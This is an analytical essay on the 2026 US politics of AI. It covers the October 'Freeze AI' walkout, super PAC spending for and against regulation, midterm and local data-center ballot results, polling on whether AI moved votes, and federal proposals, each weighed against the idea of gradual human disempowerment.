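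People worried about AI harming children already had officials to turn to. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). They relied on consumer-protection law, following an earlier case against Meta.

### The October walkout

In August, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national unions launched Irreplaceable, a nonprofit, to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and press for federal laws. On October 20 it led a walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

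About two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco, compared with the nearly 200 who had marched in the city in March. KQED gives no national total. If each of the 50 sites had drawn two dozen, about 1,200 people would have taken part, slightly more than the highest estimate for PauseAI's London march. Each rally would have been much smaller than that march, but members of Congress may care more about a small rally in their own district than a larger one elsewhere.

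Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named 18 partner organizations, and Irreplaceable later listed 22. They include the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the consumer group Public Citizen. Three are AI safety groups: Evitable, Stop the AI Race and Humans in Control.

The coalition demanded a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules. Students in Boston also called for greater public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Irreplaceable quotes AI company employees who fear extinction, then refuses to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. It also wants the people, not technology executives, to determine AI's future. This demand is a complaint about lost influence, but it assumes that executives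 are the ones gaining it.

Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. A nuclear freeze would have kept the number of warheads from growing, but employers could still hand more work to the AI models they already have during a freeze on AI development.

Humans in Control wants the winner of the 2028 presidential election to act on AI safeguards in early 2029, and is recruiting volunteers in states that vote early in the primaries. In August it appointed Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, as executive director. It accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

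### Who paid for the election campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network of super PACs, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

Its main opponent, Public First, is a network with a super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to the super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow its gift to be spent on elections. This condition has a limited effect, because a large gift for other work lets a network spend more of its remaining donations on elections.

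Gage distinguishes Public First from two committees she calls populist, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. These two worry mainly about who controls AI, and try to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it. AI industry employees and two organizations of teachers and professors fund Guardrails Alliance. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together.

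News reports give very different totals for this spending because they count different things. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI and cryptocurrency spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses White's separate figure for AI. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) covers only the side that favors regulation.

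| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | White | Super PACs for AI and cryptocurrency together |
| $79 million | Stan | AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate contests |
| $72.3 million | Gage | AI super PACs' spending in federal filings up to November 6 |
| $50.7 million | Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| $48 million | Curi | Safety groups and individual donors, up to mid-October |

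The first two totals agree. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts cryptocurrency's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The $100 million that Leading the Future announced at its launch differs from these totals because it was money that backers had promised. The network finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

Groups that favor regulation outspent the industry. Gage attributes $27.9 million of her total to pro-industry committees and $44.4 million to the safety and populist ones. Some of the $44.4 million also came from people who work in AI, so a headline about "AI money" could refer to either side.

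### Races won and lost

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan. Bores lost, which the industry could claim as a victory, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

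Overall win rates for the general election mean little because networks often support candidates who are certain to win. White gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that claimed about a 92% success rate. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

| Network | General election results, according to Gage |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won in safe seats and one other Florida race |
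| Public First | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews beat Senate candidate Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that the network spent $4.8 million on Graham, while Gage found $3.2 million in spending in federal filings.

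Public First's results are the best evidence that party mattered more than AI. The network supported candidates from both parties because of their positions on AI, but nearly all the Democrats it supported won and nearly all the Republicans lost. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will now sit in Congress.

Gage counts 11 wins out of 11 for the two populist committees. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they targeted ten people. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If each of the nine had an 85% chance of losing without any AI spending, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time. A national swing makes that more likely because it hurts all nine at once.

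The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat who lost while his party was gaining seats. The national swing doesn't explain his defeat, but one race can't show that AI-related spending caused it. Some Democrats had complained beforehand that trying to defeat members of their party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

### Whether AI moved votes

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers played a crucial or major part in their vote for Congress. But 90% said the same of government corruption, 89% of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran and 73% of immigration enforcement (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*). The question also combined AI with data centers, so the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of superintelligence.

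AI ranked much lower when pollsters asked voters for their single most important issue. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers in a *New York Times*/Siena poll that let them give any answer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Was this the AI election?*). The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told a Newsweek panel that he had found AI was the main reason for 1% of votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

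An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much the wording matters. TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and might have welcomed a low figure, but that doesn't explain the difference between two random halves of the same sample. NBC asked how much AI mattered without first asking whether it did, so its 56% probably overstates the share of votes AI affected.

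People also didn't always vote according to their views on data centers. Most Republicans opposed having one in their area but still voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) concedes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It explains that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races might also have been more willing to try the message.

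Campaigns thought the issue could help them. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). A campaign advertisement in Montana showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Christiano had also described a slow loss of control that people would struggle to notice in his 2019 essay, but that scenario would be much harder to fit into a short advertisement.

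*The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) argues that the results gave Democrats a mandate to restrain AI companies. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Lundry thinks the election was mainly about affordability, and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see. The polls support Lundry's view better, because AI ranked low whenever voters had to choose one issue.

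### The local votes on data centers

Voters decided dozens of local ballot measures on data centers, and opponents of data centers won nearly all of them. Opponents won 40 of 41 measures by most published counts and 46 of 47 by Lundry's tracker. Both totals include 13 votes in which people refused to allow or support a project, so the six extra measures on Lundry's list are all restrictions. Reason counted 39 of 41 the day after the election.

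The vote shares are the most useful part of Lundry's data for anyone planning a campaign about a slow harm. Data center opponents averaged 81% in votes on whether people wanted data centers and 79% in votes on a specific project, but only 51% in five votes on procedures, such as a rule requiring a public vote on large developments. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing.

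Five votes in small places are weak evidence, and the average rises to 57% without Harwood. Still, the result is a discouraging sign for efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment, because many of the remedies are procedures, such as requiring an official to open a file before accepting an AI recommendation.

Electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers in TrueDot's survey, at 23%, ahead of harm from AI at 15%. But more people said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote than said data centers had. In Wilmington, about 80% voted to overturn their council's rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed. Lundry concludes that much of the anger is about who gets a say.

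### What advocates can take credit for

Local organizers have the clearest claim to success, since some of these votes would not have happened without their petitions. AI safety groups can't claim much of it, because residents were already fighting over land, water and electricity.

Safety and populist donors may have made it less risky for candidates to criticize AI. Jacob Eliosoff, an investment manager who gave to candidates in both parties, told Curi he didn't want the AI industry to silence politicians as he thought the cryptocurrency industry had in 2024. Sledge found that by late October the networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. But public anger about data centers could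 have caused much of this retreat even without opposing super PACs.

Nobody can show that AI spending decided who controls Congress. The Center for AI Safety had reason to claim a victory, but its newsletter *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls AI's influence on the congressional results unclear. Before the vote, Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, had set a demanding test: candidates who took industry money and opposed real regulation would have to lose, and people would have to understand that money as a central reason. Several such candidates lost, but the polls don't show that voters rejected them because of the money.

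### Proposals in Washington

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). If the ban would cover existing systems, as the headline claims, the bill would address gradual disempowerment more than most proposals to stop superintelligence, because employers already use those systems.

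The bill has not become law. In November Casar called a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), a priority for the next Congress. The ban might prevent a sudden jump in capabilities, but it wouldn't stop an agency from relying on a model that people had built.

President Trump's position shifted several times that autumn. In September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax," as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). In October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns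 against robust regulations* (2026).

His opposition matters because Democrats appear to lack the votes to overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own. Right after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, estimated that they might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so even a united party would need four more. To override a veto with every member voting, it would need 11 more votes in the Senate and at least 29 more in the House. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, also expect divisions within the party, because many different kinds of Democrats won and they agree on little about AI.

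The table compares the main proposals with the problem of slow loss of human influence.

| Proposal | Would it measure the loss? | Would it limit the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not directly, though the new department could be told to | Partly, depending on how many existing systems it covered |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | No | Only by slowing future AI |
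| Super Intelligence Force's first report, on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models | No | No |
| Local data center bans | No | Slightly, by making computing power scarcer |
| Rules on layoffs caused by AI | Partly, if employers had to report them | Partly, but not where employers stop hiring |

Data center bans could have the quickest effect. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of planned US capacity. Scarcer computing power would slow AI's spread through offices, at least until companies built data centers elsewhere.

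Layoff rules come closest to a measurement, but they are only an idea so far. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser on the Newsweek panel, raised them but admitted that officials would struggle to tell when automation had caused a job loss. The rules would also miss white-collar jobs that employers never created.

Congress could begin with hearings, which don't require the president's signature. Casar said before the election that Democrats would summon AI executives if they won the House, according to Hashim and colleagues. A committee could ask those executives how many government customers use their systems to recommend decisions, and how often officials overrule the recommendations.

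### One broad movement or a narrow one

Before the election, advocates disagreed about whether AI safety groups should join campaigns over jobs, children and data centers. Alex McCoy of Humans First argued in Transformer that AI safety alone will never match the industry's money and influence, so it needs allies with power of their own. He would put the people AI has hurt most at the center, because they "are going to fight the hardest." John Sherman, now president of the AI Risk Network, described local grievances as "side roads" toward the risk of extinction.

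Anton Leicht thinks that popular causes, such as data center moratoriums, don't necessarily make good policy and may crowd extinction risk out of whatever law passes. He also worries that experts could lose credibility.

The results support McCoy and Sherman's view of where political power lies. Residents with ordinary complaints won 40 of 41 local votes, a record no AI safety group has come close to matching, while Bores lost despite about $15 million from Public First. The comparison is a little unfair to Public First, since Bores faced a well-funded attack and a rival with a similar position.

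Voters mostly won control over land use, which fits Leicht's warning. The Democratic campaign committee's suggested messages mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key House races, and they focused on tax breaks for developers. Congress could settle that issue without making any AI system safer or keeping any decision under human control.

The broader movement still discusses extinction, however. Irreplaceable quotes AI researchers on it at length, and Sanders and Casar wrote their bill about superintelligence. No poll shows that experts have lost credibility by joining the movement. Leicht's prediction was about legislation, so the test is whether the next Congress passes rules on electricity bills and chatbots for children but none on control of advanced AI.

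A broad movement also risks becoming partisan. The populist committees mainly attacked Republicans, but a law will still need some Republican votes. Public First tried to build support in both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost, so it has few allies to supply those votes.

Gradual disempowerment gives advocates another reason to prefer a broad movement. A narrow campaign that kept extinction at its center, as Leicht wants, could succeed completely without addressing work or government decisions. A broad movement at least includes people who care about both.

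### The same alarm under other names

Many of these people already describe parts of gradual disempowerment in their own words. Mamo said the voters he met felt the world was "less and less in their control" and weren't angry about one specific thing AI was doing. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works."

Unions raise the economic part of gradual disempowerment. Young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared for the careers they were just starting, and others worried about taking on debt to learn skills that AI would make worthless. They are describing the loss of entry-level work before anyone can tell from the statistics whether AI caused it. Unlike applicants who were never hired, they have a union that can bargain over it.

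People who complain about corruption and corporate power raise the political part of gradual disempowerment. Irwin and colleagues describe a general sense among voters that government puts the wealthy ahead of the will of the people. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar, a state that no longer needs its citizens. But most campaigners blame particular billionaires. Replacing or taxing those billionaires would not remove the competition that pushes every company and ministry to rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect company owners to eventually lose control too, which a campaign against those owners has little reason to mention.

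None of the groups in the walkout or the elections campaigned mainly on decisions that people willingly hand to AI because it makes them well. Few residents get angry when a benefits office works faster, and no developer is on the ballot. The groups also didn't ask the government to track how much it still depends on its own staff, taxpayers or soldiers. Their members could supply some of that information. For example, National Nurses United could ask nurses each year how often they overrule an AI recommendation and whether their hospital still lets them.
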